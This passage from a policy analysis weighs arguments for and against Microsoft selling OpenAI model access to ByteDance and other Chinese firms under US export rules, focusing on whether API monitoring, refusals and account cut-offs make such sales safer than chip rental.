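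A broader argument is that the United States gains when foreign companies use American technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the chip rule, it wrote that the country was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". Judson Althoff made a commercial version of this argument when he told Microsoft's sales staff that the company was linking American and Chinese AI. If ByteDance builds a shopping assistant for Brazil with GPT instead of Kimi, its payments go to an American company rather than helping a Chinese developer pay for its next model.

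The bureau was not writing about ByteDance, however, and it made the statement while restricting Chinese companies' access to chips. ByteDance is also a poor example of a customer that becomes dependent on American technology. It has bought OpenAI's models for years, but it has also kept developing Doubao and become a competitor. The argument is stronger for a Chinese retailer or hotel chain that would otherwise pay a Chinese developer and has no plans to train its own model.

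Microsoft can also cite its safeguards. According to a Particle.news summary, it hosts the models outside China, sells only to established companies and uses automated monitoring to limit misuse. Hosting the models abroad makes the sales safer by helping to protect the weights, but it isn't a reason to sell to ByteDance, because not selling would protect them just as well.

The best argument for the sales is that Microsoft can monitor ByteDance's use of the models and cut it off. OpenAI gave a similar reason in July 2026 for supplying certain Chinese-owned companies. API access is much easier to control than the alternatives. If ByteDance asked GPT to help it break into a company's network, the model could refuse, and Microsoft could investigate the account. ByteDance could instead run an open-weight model on rented chips and remove its safeguards, and the owner of the chips might never see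 the request. The bureau's stated concerns about cyber-espionage and disinformation therefore apply more strongly to chip rental than to API access.

This argument depends on whether Microsoft monitors its Chinese customers and is willing to act on what it finds. Ford and Hawkins reported that these customers face no heightened monitoring, and Microsoft would lose a very large customer if it closed ByteDance's account. ByteDance would also keep every answer it had already saved. Washington could deal with part of this problem without banning the sales, by requiring Microsoft to report suspected distillation and to watch customers more closely if they develop their own models. If the bureau decided that the chip rule covers API access, it could make those requirements a condition of Microsoft's licence.
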